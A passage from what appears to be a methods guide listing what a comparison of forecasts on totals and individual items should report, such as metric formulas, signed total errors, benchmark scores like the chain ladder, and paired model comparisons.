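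### What a comparison should report

Baygin and colleagues provide a general reporting checklist with 13 items. A comparison of forecasts on both totals and items should include at least the following:

- the decision, the quantity it needs and the metric that decides the ranking, with a statement of whether the team chose them before seeing the results
- the formula for every metric, the sign convention, the units, and the treatment of zero and negative values
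- the signed total error for each test date or portfolio, with the average, the spread and the number of separate tests
- the total error for the segments that hold most of the money
- at least one item metric that matches the purpose of the item forecasts, and whether the result pools all items or averages over groups
- the training loss, the metric used to choose the model's settings, and any correction applied to the forecasts before scoring
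- the same scores for a simple benchmark, such as the chain ladder or last month's sales
- a paired comparison of the leading models, and the result without the few items that affect it most
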